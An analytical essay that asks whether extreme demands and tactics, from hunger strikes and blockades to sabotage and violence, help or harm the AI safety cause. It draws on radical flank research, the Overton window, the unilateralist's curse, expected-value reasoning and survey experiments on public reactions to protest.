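# Do extreme measures against AI development help or harm the AI safety cause?

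## Extreme measures and the two claims about their effects

The AI safety cause is the effort to have governments and developers reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the risk that it kills or disempowers humanity. Most people in it ask for policies that officials already discuss, such as testing powerful models and requiring disclosure. Some ask for much more, up to a worldwide ban on building the most capable systems, and a few have gone on hunger strike or broken the law. An extreme measure is a demand or action far outside what most officials or voters currently accept. People who share this fear of AI disagree about whether such measures help. Critics expect them to backfire, leaving the cause worse off than if nobody had taken them, while defenders expect them to make serious regulation thinkable.

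### Why ordinary politics looks too slow

For most of the AI safety cause's history, its advocates worked from inside institutions. The article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, calls this the "inside game", in which advocates take jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks and argue for caution there. This led to a Biden administration executive order in October 2023 that included transparency duties, a British state institute that evaluates models, and adversarial testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Much of this proved fragile, as Donald Trump rescinded the order and the EU has since postponed parts of its Act.

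Most political movements wait out their setbacks, but activists who expect AI to match human abilities within a few years think they have little time. Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, told Transformer that he takes hope from the abolition of slavery. But abolition in Britain took about fifty years: campaigners founded their committee in 1787, won a ban on the slave trade in 1807, and needed three more decades to end slavery itself. Industry money and the weakness of ordinary protest add to the impatience. A network of political committees started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Michael Trazzi, one of the 2025 hunger strikers, concluded after attending a small, brief PauseAI demonstration that companies respond only to people who come back every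 day and make themselves annoying.

None of this is evidence that a stronger measure would work. Short timelines are also a reason against stronger measures, because they leave the cause little time to recover from a mistake.

### Two scales: the demand and the tactic

The word "extreme" is too broad on its own, since it covers both a proposal in a magazine and a firebomb. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock review how scholars use the related word "radical". Scholars apply it to a group's methods, to the extent of the change it seeks, and to its rhetoric and willingness to compromise. The third use describes a group's temperament, so the first two are enough to classify a single proposal or act.

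Demands range from a short pause to a ban backed by military force. One of the milder demands came in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the company OpenAI. An indefinite moratorium would go further, halting the training of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power with no end date. A 2025 statement called for something close to that, a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The most extreme demand is for a treaty backed by military force. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine in 2023 for a global ban under which states would be willing to bomb data centers that violated it.

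Tactics have their own ladder:

- A hunger strike is lawful and endangers only the striker. Trazzi fasted for a week outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
- A blockade physically stops work or access. In November 2026 protesters broke into the building site of a Microsoft data center in Amsterdam and climbed a crane to keep construction from going ahead, and police detained between 150 and 200 of them, according to NDTV's *Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site* (2026).
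- Sabotage damages property. A mild case is the one that Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, describes: about ten people smashed the windows of a building in Montreal that belongs to Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and sprayed slogans on it, among them "burn the data centers".
- Violence against people is the last step. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the accused man was in court in July 2026, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

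Violence against people is wrong whether or not it backfires; only its effects are at issue here.

Two of these examples have no known tie to the AI safety cause. The Amsterdam protesters objected to surveillance, AI warfare and what one of them called "AI slop", and the Montreal vandals left little beyond their slogans. Both examples still matter because a voter who sees broken glass at an AI institute may not ask which faction broke it. Chenoweth and Schock allow for outside groups in their data by coding armed groups that grow out of a campaign separately from those that merely operate in the same country at the same time.

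Sabotage is also hard to classify. Chenoweth and Schock count an act as violent only if it harms or threatens people, so damage to an empty building would be nonviolent. Other researchers group property destruction with violence. A finding about "violent protest" may therefore include or exclude sabotage, depending on the researchers' definition.

The scales for demands and tactics should be kept separate because position on one does little to predict position on the other. In *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*, Turki (2026) reports on the European protests that included the Amsterdam break-in. All the groups wanted a moratorium on new large data centers, but some occupied a building site while others organized local opposition in Berlin. PauseAI demands something well beyond current policy but forbids its members any illegal activity. Yudkowsky's treaty is the easiest case to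 misclassify. Governments would carry out its airstrike to enforce the agreement, so the airstrike is part of his demand, and his tactic was to write an article.

Experimental evidence also supports separating radical tactics from radical agendas. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants read about one group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied independently, then about a moderate group whose description never changed. Support for the moderate group was higher when the first group used radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda had no detectable effect on that support. Neither experiment was about AI safety, and survey responses are a limited guide to politics, but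 the result is a good reason not to apply findings about blockades to treaty proposals.

A measure's place on either scale depends on who is judging it and when. The sociologist Herbert Haines defines radicalism by how much legitimacy the relevant outside audiences grant to a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's 1988 book on the civil rights movement, repeats his example that white Americans once considered the NAACP radical, though it later became the model of a moderate organization.

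### Five ways to backfire

Critics who warn that extreme measures could backfire have at least five mechanisms in mind. A measure can trigger one without triggering the others.

Extreme measures can discredit moderates by association. People who hear of a blockade or an attack think worse of everyone who warns about AI, including moderates who want a testing law. Transformer quotes Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who opposes building a mass movement, as arguing that a popular strategy "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Chenoweth and Schock add that a bad reputation tends to come with lower participation and less support from outside allies.

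Polarization, the division of opinion along party lines, can harm the AI safety cause even if average support doesn't fall. If one party adopts a ban on advanced AI and the other opposes it, as many voters may favor regulation as before, but every law will depend on the next election. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in this way in the United States and that his group must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

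Racing and secrecy involve developers and states more than the public. Racing means being less careful because a rival might get there first. A company that expects a moratorium next year has a reason to train its largest model this year, and a country that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Developers who fear a ban or sabotage may stop disclosing what they build. A pause can also create a compute overhang, which is unused computing power that builds up and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Unlike a loss of public support, an overhang arises only if campaigners win a pause.

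Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures and secrecy. The claim that AI could kill everyone is of this type, and it may be correct. The risk is that officials who believe it could focus on how powerful AI is, ignore the warning that nobody can control it, and try to build it first, in secret and under military direction. A campaign that few people believe is unlikely to cause this.

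Repression means surveillance, prosecution or restriction that raises the cost of protest. Chenoweth and Schock note that the public tends to accept a crackdown on violent challengers as legitimate, and that states sometimes label peaceful movements violent or terrorist to get the same license. Peaceful critics of AI already attract police attention. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, obtained a law enforcement document that shows police scanning social media for posts against AI data centers. That does not establish that any extreme act caused the monitoring, which is the link the backfire claim needs. (Scholars of civil resistance use "backfire" for nearly the opposite event, when a crackdown on peaceful protesters turns the public against the government.)

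Different measures affect the cause through different routes. A treaty proposal in a magazine will not provoke a police response but may greatly alarm developers. A firebomb will do little to change a rival laboratory's training schedule, but it can discredit people who had no part in it. Effects can also cancel out. Chenoweth and Schock point out that a violent wing may protect some activists while driving others away, so that a study of the total effect finds none. A measure can therefore do real harm through one route even when studies find no overall effect.

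### The Overton window

Defenders of extreme measures usually rely on one of two ideas, which they often conflate. The better known is the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without losing office.

Joseph Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he needed to explain to potential donors why they should fund an organization that could neither pass laws nor campaign in elections. He ordered the possible policies on an issue from least to most government intervention and made a brochure with a cardboard slider that marked the range open to politicians at a given time. He called this range the window of political possibilities. His colleagues renamed it the Overton window after he died in 2003, according to the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025).

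Russell (2006), in the center's first published article on the idea for general readers, explains the argument behind the slider. Politicians want to win re-election, so they support only policies their voters will tolerate, even when they privately think another policy is better. A group that wants something outside the window should therefore work on public opinion. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan, where no politician in the 1980s could seriously propose charter schools (public schools that operate independently). By 2006 they were well established. Lehman (2009), then the center's president, says that social change comes first, then political change, then policy change, and that politicians rarely move the window on their own. The window can also narrow, or move away from a policy that politicians once supported.

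Many people who invoke the Overton window mean that an outrageous demand makes a merely ambitious one look reasonable, which Overton did not propose. Pulse Uganda's *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream*, a syndicated New York Times article, rejects that reading outright and blames its spread on a novel by the broadcaster Glenn Beck. In Overton's account, a demand for an AI treaty shifts the window by persuading people that a treaty is a good idea. If the demand persuades nobody, there is no reason, on his account, to expect a milder law to become easier to pass. The demand might still help a milder law through contrast, but that is a separate hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

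### The radical flank effect

The second idea comes from sociology. Jo Freeman wrote in 1975 of a radical flank in the American women's movement, and Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984 in his work on the civil rights movement. It refers to the change that a movement's radical wing causes in support for its moderates. Popular use of the term tends to emphasize benefit, but Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, allows for harm, benefit or both at once. His definition includes third parties outside the movement, and the effect occurs in the views and budgets of funders, officials and the public.

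In a positive radical flank effect, moderates gain because they look reasonable next to the radicals, or because officials facing a crisis settle with the people they can talk to. In a negative one, people judge the whole movement by the radicals' reputation. This is the same as the discredit route. Simpson and colleagues connect the two versions to patterns that psychologists have long studied: contrast, where an extreme example makes a similar case look milder, and assimilation, where it makes that case look more extreme. Someone who says that an act "will have a radical flank effect" therefore hasn't said whether it will help.

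The window claim is about which policies a politician can consider, while the flank claim is about whether moderate organizations gain or lose support. They are easy to confuse because both involve something extreme making something else acceptable. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, observes that advocates call the positive flank effect "shifting the Overton Window", but its own survey shows why the two should be kept separate. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, and Social Change Lab questioned the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys, but the rise had a slightly negative association with awareness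 of Just Stop Oil, which could have been due to chance. Social Change Lab attributes the rise largely to media coverage of the UN climate summit, which overlapped with the protests.

The Overton window can also move without a radical flank, as in the Mackinac Center's account of drunk-driving laws. In that account, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, lobbied for decades until tough penalties became law in every American state and a politician who proposed weakening them would have been in trouble.

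For AI, the two claims need different evidence. If a call for a worldwide ban has shifted the Overton window, officials should be sponsoring or at least discussing measures they used to dismiss, much as Bernie Sanders's Medicare for All bill went from no Senate co-sponsors in 2013 to 16 four years later. If a blockade has had a positive flank effect, groups such as PauseAI should be getting more donations, members or meetings with officials than they otherwise would. A ban proposal could bring the licensing of AI developers into a parliament's debates while damaging the reputation of licensing's moderate supporters, and a blockade could do the reverse.

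## How to estimate whether a measure helps or harms

Many arguments about extreme measures are vague about what would have happened without them. Before estimating the size of an effect, an evaluator has to specify the measure, the baseline, the outcome, the audiences and the time horizon.

The measure should be specific, such as a one-week lawful fast outside a single company's offices in support of a pause. People can at least argue usefully about the effect of that fast, while "radical protest" is too broad for anyone to estimate its effect. The baseline is the future without the measure, which may differ from the present. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited Just Stop Oil's M25 blockade with a rise in support for climate policies that was probably due more to the UN summit. The baseline also includes what the same people would have done instead. If the activist would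 otherwise have spent the week briefing legislators, the fast helps only if it does more good than the briefings would have.

A measure should be judged by how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Attention is the easiest outcome to count, but it is a poor guide because an act can lead the evening news without changing any votes. When the effect on catastrophe is too remote to estimate, an evaluator can estimate the effect on the passage of a particular law instead, provided they also state how much the law would help. If a campaign raises the chance of a licensing law by 5 percentage points, and the law would cut the chance of catastrophe by 4 points, the campaign cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 points (5% of 4) through that route. A fairly small harm elsewhere, such as a developer hurrying its next training run, could cancel that benefit.

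The evaluator should list the audiences separately, because voters, legislators, donors, developers, foreign governments and the police may react to the same act in opposite ways. The group that pollsters survey may not be the one that matters most.

The time horizon can reverse the answer too. Irritation at a blockade might fade in a month, while a party's hostility to AI regulation might last for decades. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can reasonably discount slow harms, but then they have to discount slow benefits as well. Long-term effects are also harder to predict. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Philip Tetlock's decades of scoring expert predictions about world events, which showed that forecasters have real skill at short range but that even the best drift toward chance a few years out. An estimate of a protest's effect on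 a bill next spring therefore deserves more trust than an estimate of its effect on the next decade's politics.

### High stakes and the sign of the effect

With those choices made, the expected value of a measure is:

value = V × Δp − c

V, the stakes, is how much better a good outcome is than a bad one. Δp is the change in the probability of the good outcome compared with the baseline. The direct losses, c, include money, time, injuries and prison sentences. The formula covers only consequences, not whether an act is permissible.

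If V is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone alive, a measure that improved the odds by one in a million would be worth 8,000 lives in expectation, far more than almost any direct cost of a protest. People who say that anything is worth trying when everyone's life is at stake are reasoning this way, and they are right that c is small by comparison. But Δp can also be negative, and a measure that worsened the odds by one in a million would lose 8,000 lives in expectation. A larger V would make that loss larger.

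Some philosophers dispute the size of V. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, if the risk of extinction is high in every future century, reducing it in this one is less valuable, because humanity may not survive long enough to benefit. A smaller V would shrink both the gain from a good measure and the loss from a bad one. Direct costs would then matter more, but a measure that backfires still wouldn't help.

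The sign of Δp depends on how large the possible gains and losses are, as well as how likely they are. In a hypothetical case, a measure has a 60% chance of raising the probability of a good outcome by 2 percentage points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 4. Its expected effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 points, so it does harm on average even though it will probably help. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is an expected loss of 32 million lives. The measure would break even if its chance of backfiring were one third, which is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 2 / (2 + 4). If the possible loss were no larger than the possible gain, the measure could tolerate a 50% chance of backfiring.

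An evaluator should also lower the estimated value of a measure that came out best in a long comparison. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes the optimizer's curse: whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to get less than they expected, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Suppose a campaigner compares ten tactics that have no effect, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.5.

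### The unilateralist's curse

A similar problem arises when many people judge one measure and any of them can carry it out alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call it the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

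"The Unilateralist's Curse" models N people who each want to act only if the act would do good overall. Each person estimates the effect, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true effect is −1 and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A person then acts by mistake only if their error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N people acts is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which is about 50% for four people and about 82% for ten.

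Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the most optimistic person decides what happens. The reverse problem doesn't arise with good measures, because somebody will almost certainly take them.

The model fits better when fewer people have to agree. It fits sabotage closely, because one person can commit it and nobody can undo it afterward. It fits a blockade less well, because the organizers must first persuade a couple of hundred people to come. A treaty needs governments to agree, and it can have the opposite problem. If any one government can block it, the most pessimistic government decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

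The 82% figure also depends on the ten people making independent errors. Many people in the AI safety cause read the same authors and talk to one another, so their errors are probably correlated. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance that anyone acted would fall to 16%, but consulting each other would no longer catch the mistake.

### How much to defer to others

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts more often than it should. The most obvious way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This won't always work, because people may not know who else is considering the same act, or may still disagree after a long discussion. Consulting others is especially hard for someone considering a crime.

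Another method does not require people to communicate. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because winning would mean that everyone else valued it less. Similarly, a person can assume that their own estimate of a measure's value is the highest in the group, and ask what the measure is likely to be worth if so. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a person acts on it, in a case where the true effects of possible acts vary around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates. Each person's estimate should be above 0.54 in a group of two and above 1 in a group of four.

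People can also keep their own opinion and defer only in what they do, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". They might obey existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. If the ten people in the example voted, the chance of a mistaken majority would be about 0.2%, compared with an 82% chance that at least one of them would act if each decided separately. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

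*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the curse in its full form applies only to people who act on their first impression. A more careful person notices that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that everyone else's restraint would be evidence against acting. But if everyone reasons this way and holds back, restraint stops being informative. The stable solution is for people with a favorable impression to act only some of the time. In a group of 15 whose impressions are right 75% of the time, that means about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, this cuts the chance that someone takes a harmful act from 99% to about 43%. A majority vote would cut it to about 2%, so even perfectly rational people do much better by consulting each other.

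Too much deference also does harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of the people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that loyalty, punishment and the habit of deference already suppress most unilateral action. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the principle requires, in which case following it deliberately would overcorrect. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than those who did damage, but they concede that unilateral action may have been good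 for humanity overall.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a chemist can safely send a doubtful drug candidate forward because later trials are designed to catch its dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI is all three. This supports a common complaint among AI safety advocates that the most optimistic developer decides for everybody. But activists who make this complaint should accept that it also applies to their own most optimistic members.

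The weight to give other people's restraint depends on their reasons for it. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good and disagrees only about the facts. Many of Ellsberg's colleagues had helped run the policy that the Pentagon Papers discredited, so their silence was weak evidence that leaking was wrong. An AI company's employees may own shares in it, so their silence is weak evidence too. Restraint is much better evidence when it comes from people who share the fear of AI and would gain nothing by holding back. PauseAI's ban on illegal activity is evidence of this kind, although a public organization also has legal reasons for such a rule.

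### Gambling from a losing position

Some people reply that caution makes sense only when things are going well. If humanity is almost certain to lose control of AI, they argue, a measure with a small chance of preventing that is worth trying even if it would probably make matters worse.

Hockey has an example of this logic. With the Boston Bruins a goal behind and a minute left in a 1931 game, their coach replaced the goalie with an extra attacker. The move failed, but Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid 'Sudden Death' Situations* reports that the investor Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown of New York University studied it and found it sound, and that coaches often make it too late. According to IBJ, the move makes sense when losing by five goals is no worse for a team than losing by one.

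Suppose a team needs a score of 3 to win, and its scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its chance of winning is about 0.1%. A riskier strategy that lowers the average to −1 but doubles the standard deviation raises that chance to about 2.3%. The gamble makes sense because it makes winning more likely, which means Δp is positive. The formula therefore still applies to this argument, and showing that a measure is high-variance doesn't show that it is worth taking.

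When a good outcome is already unlikely, a risky measure is more attractive in one way, because there is less left to lose. The illustrative measure above had a 40% chance of lowering the chance of a good outcome by 4 points. If that chance is only 1% to start with, backfire can lower it by at most 1 point, and the expected effect becomes 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8 points. The measure is worth taking whenever the starting chance is below 3%. But this assumes that the measure could still add 2 points, tripling the chance of a good outcome when almost nothing works. If it could add only half a point, the expected effect at a 1% starting chance is −0.1 points.

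The gambler also has to be right that the position is nearly lost. Kraus (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the position is nearly lost, in which case the measure gains 0.8 points, and a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case the measure loses 0.4. The expected effect is then −0.04 points. With these gains and losses, the measure helps on average only if the chance that the position is nearly lost is above one in three.

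Outside hockey, some defeats are worse than others. *Down by 30*, a LessWrong discussion of the same strategy in sport, includes the objection that no real game is played only once. A failed gamble on AI could lead to new restrictions on protest that last even if AI turns out to be safe. It could also make a catastrophe happen sooner, and if everyone lost ten years of life as a result, that would be a large loss.

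*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another LessWrong post, argues for trying to win even when the odds are long. It takes the idea of an "out" from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player works out which cards could still save the game and plays as though one of them will come. The post warns that this approach does not justify crazy or violent plans, most of which are unlikely to work. Commenters add that card players know what is in their deck, whereas nobody knows every way the AI problem might still be solved, so a desperate act could destroy a solution that the person acting never noticed. One commenter also notes that it is much easier to find a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem.

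Another commenter expects that a hundred people playing to their outs separately would often work against each other. The unilateralist's curse applies to them as well, since whoever is most convinced that the position is hopeless will gamble first. A hockey team avoids this because one coach decides when the goalie leaves the ice.

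## How the public reacts to extreme protest in experiments

Researchers have used survey experiments to measure how the public reacts to extreme protest. They give randomly chosen groups of people different descriptions of a protest, often an invented one, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference in their answers must come from the descriptions. Most of the protests in these experiments were about climate change, animal rights or similar causes. There appears to be no published experiment on protest against AI.

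### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests for causes that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. The protesters' actions ranged from mild to extreme. The paper defines extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its actions were more extreme.

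In five of the six experiments, people also gave less support to the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their politics. Defenders of disruption sometimes argue that it doesn't matter if people hate the protesters as long as they like the cause, but this works only if hating the protesters doesn't make people support the cause less.

Feinberg and colleagues argue that extreme protest loses support because people identify less with the protesters, meaning they see the protesters less as people like themselves. Their analysis of the last three experiments suggested a longer sequence, in which people judged the extreme act immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less, and supported it less. The drop in support is better established than this sequence, which comes from a statistical analysis of answers that people gave in the same survey.

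The "dilemma" is that the acts that bring a movement publicity also reduce its support. The evidence that they bring publicity comes from earlier research. An earlier version of the paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, circulated in 2017 and is still widely available. It has only three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, so the published version is the better one to cite. But the working paper's summary also describes two studies in which political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought such tactics won popular support. If the experiments are right, those activists were mistaken, and an organizer's confidence that a blockade will win people over is weak evidence that it will.

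In notes on *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden, who later co-wrote a study of Just Stop Oil, objects that every participant in the experiments is shown a protest, whereas in real life extreme protests get far more coverage than moderate ones. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and persuades 2% of them, while a blockade reaches a million and persuades 1%. The march wins over 200 people and the blockade 10,000. But if the blockade instead puts off 1% of its audience, it loses 10,000 people, and the extra coverage makes things worse. Both cases are consistent with a finding that extreme protest persuades less than moderate protest. Greater coverage therefore favors the blockade only if hearing about it is better for the cause than hearing nothing.

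*New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (PsyPost, 2020) also describes some limits that Feinberg and colleagues accept. The public probably regards some extreme acts as justified, and activists don't always want public support. *New study reveals public's feelings on climate protest tactics and targets* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the effect of nonviolent civil disobedience on support for climate action may depend heavily on how appropriate people find the tactic and the target. A blockade of an AI company's offices might therefore do better than one on a motorway, but nobody seems to have tested this.

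### When radicals make moderates look better

Willer and Feinberg then joined the sociologist Brent Simpson for the two experiments described earlier, in which a moderate group gained support when another group used radical tactics. Their climate experiment had 1,656 participants and used an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some participants read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that its members had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars. Depending on the version, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied, educated people and held peaceful demonstrations.

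Support for the moderate group Global Warming Warning averaged 73.2 on a 100-point scale among people who had read about stone-throwers and 69.3 among those who had read about marchers. In the animal rights experiment, which had 1,116 participants, support for the moderates averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had not. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be the stronger supporter of the moderates about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

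In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the moderate group's gain to contrast. People who had read about stone-throwing rated the moderate climate group's tactics as less radical (14.9 out of 100, compared with 19.1 among those who had not) and identified with the group more. Identification thus explains both the harm to radicals and the benefit to moderates, since people identify less with a group they find immoral and more with one that looks reasonable by comparison.

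A radical agenda did not raise support for the moderates in either experiment, though it slightly increased identification with the moderate animal rights group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than words, since a mission statement may be public relations. Another possible reason is that the agendas differed less than the tactics did. Participants rated the one-year deadline 26 points more radical than the 15-year one, but they rated stone-throwing 46 points more radical than marching.

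In the animal rights experiment, an extreme demand reduced support for the group making it and did not increase support for the moderates. Support for the first group was 4.46 out of seven when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals for food and other products. Radical tactics also helped the moderates less when the first group had a radical agenda. The gain shrank from 0.42 points to 0.05 in the animal rights experiment, and from 5.1 to 2.6 in the climate one. Those differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to doubt that a group with extreme demands and extreme tactics would help moderates as much as the headline result suggests.

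The design of the experiments also favored contrast between the two groups, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about one group right after the other. If a week had passed in between, they might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones. Even without a delay, there were signs of this reaction. Once the researchers accounted for participants' belief that others supported the moderate group, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for that group was negative. The experiments also left out a movement's opponents, who would try to blur the two groups together.

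The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* examines reactions to protests that included blocking public transportation and damaging infrastructure. These protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, and more extreme acts reduced them further. A more moderate climate group did not benefit from the contrast with the activists.

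### Sympathizers and opponents

The average reaction can hide differences between people who already like a cause and people who don't. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested this with invented newspaper articles about two protest groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in a third a peaceful main group shared the cause with a violent one. Each group's description stayed the same across versions, so any change in support for the peaceful group had to come from the other group. They measured support as willingness to join a protest, give money or post on social media.

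The first study had 485 British participants and concerned a university that cut back on sustainable catering. The violent activists harassed people who were eating meat and injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 when the other group was violent and 3.36 when the other group was also peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect that Simpson and colleagues found. Support for the violent group was no lower beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

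The second study, with 455 Americans, was about fracking, and its violent activists burned cars and vandalized the mayor's house. This time the comparison hurt the violent group, whose support fell from 2.70 to 1.91. Support for the peaceful group rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, which could have been chance. But with only about 150 readers per version, the study had about a 70% chance of missing a real effect that small. Dasch and colleagues also point out that the American article described the two groups as having split over tactics, while the British one gave them no shared history. American readers may have wondered whether the peaceful group was entirely separate.

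Sympathizers in the American study reacted more strongly to tactics than opponents did. Among people well above average in environmental concern, support for the smaller group was 2.2 points lower when it was violent than when it was peaceful. Among people well below average, the gap was 1.2 points. Opponents had less support to withdraw, since few of them would have marched or donated anyway. Only sympathizers gave the peaceful group more support when the smaller group was violent, though the study was too small to show that opponents differed from them on this. Almost everyone in the British sample was sympathetic, so that study couldn't compare sympathizers with opponents.

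Opponents respond differently when the tactic is disruptive but nonviolent. In *Disrupting the System Constructively*, Shuman, Saguy and colleagues studied nonnormative nonviolent action, which breaks social rules without hurting anyone. Among members of an advantaged group who resisted change, it raised support for concessions to a disadvantaged group more than ordinary peaceful protest or violence. It had no such advantage among sympathizers. The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing the action as "constructive disruption", which upsets the existing order but seems intended to improve things.

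The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Dasch and colleagues asked who would join or donate, and violence put off the people most likely to do so. Shuman and colleagues asked who would accept a concession, which opponents can do without liking the protesters. For the AI safety cause, violence would therefore probably do the most damage to recruitment, while a peaceful sit-in might lead some skeptics to accept concessions. The second inference is weaker, because opponents of AI regulation are not an advantaged group deciding whether to share power with a disadvantaged one.

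### Real protests

Surveys taken around a real protest measure reactions to real groups rather than invented ones, but people aren't randomly assigned. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys that Social Change Lab ran before and after Just Stop Oil's M25 blockade. For each one-point rise in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil, their support for Friends of the Earth tended to rise by 0.09 points and their identification with it by 0.14.

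Social Change Lab notes that support for Friends of the Earth grew from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase of about 1.75 million people. Just Stop Oil probably didn't cause most of that increase. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that would raise support for Friends of the Earth by about 0.02 points. The actual gain was 0.06 points, so awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for roughly a third of it.

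Even that third may not be causal. People who heard more about Just Stop Oil may have followed the news more closely during that month's UN climate summit, and the summit may have warmed them to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that these people's support for climate policies should then have risen faster too, and it didn't. This is reasonable, but the survey also asked people about both groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast, as it may have in the laboratory.

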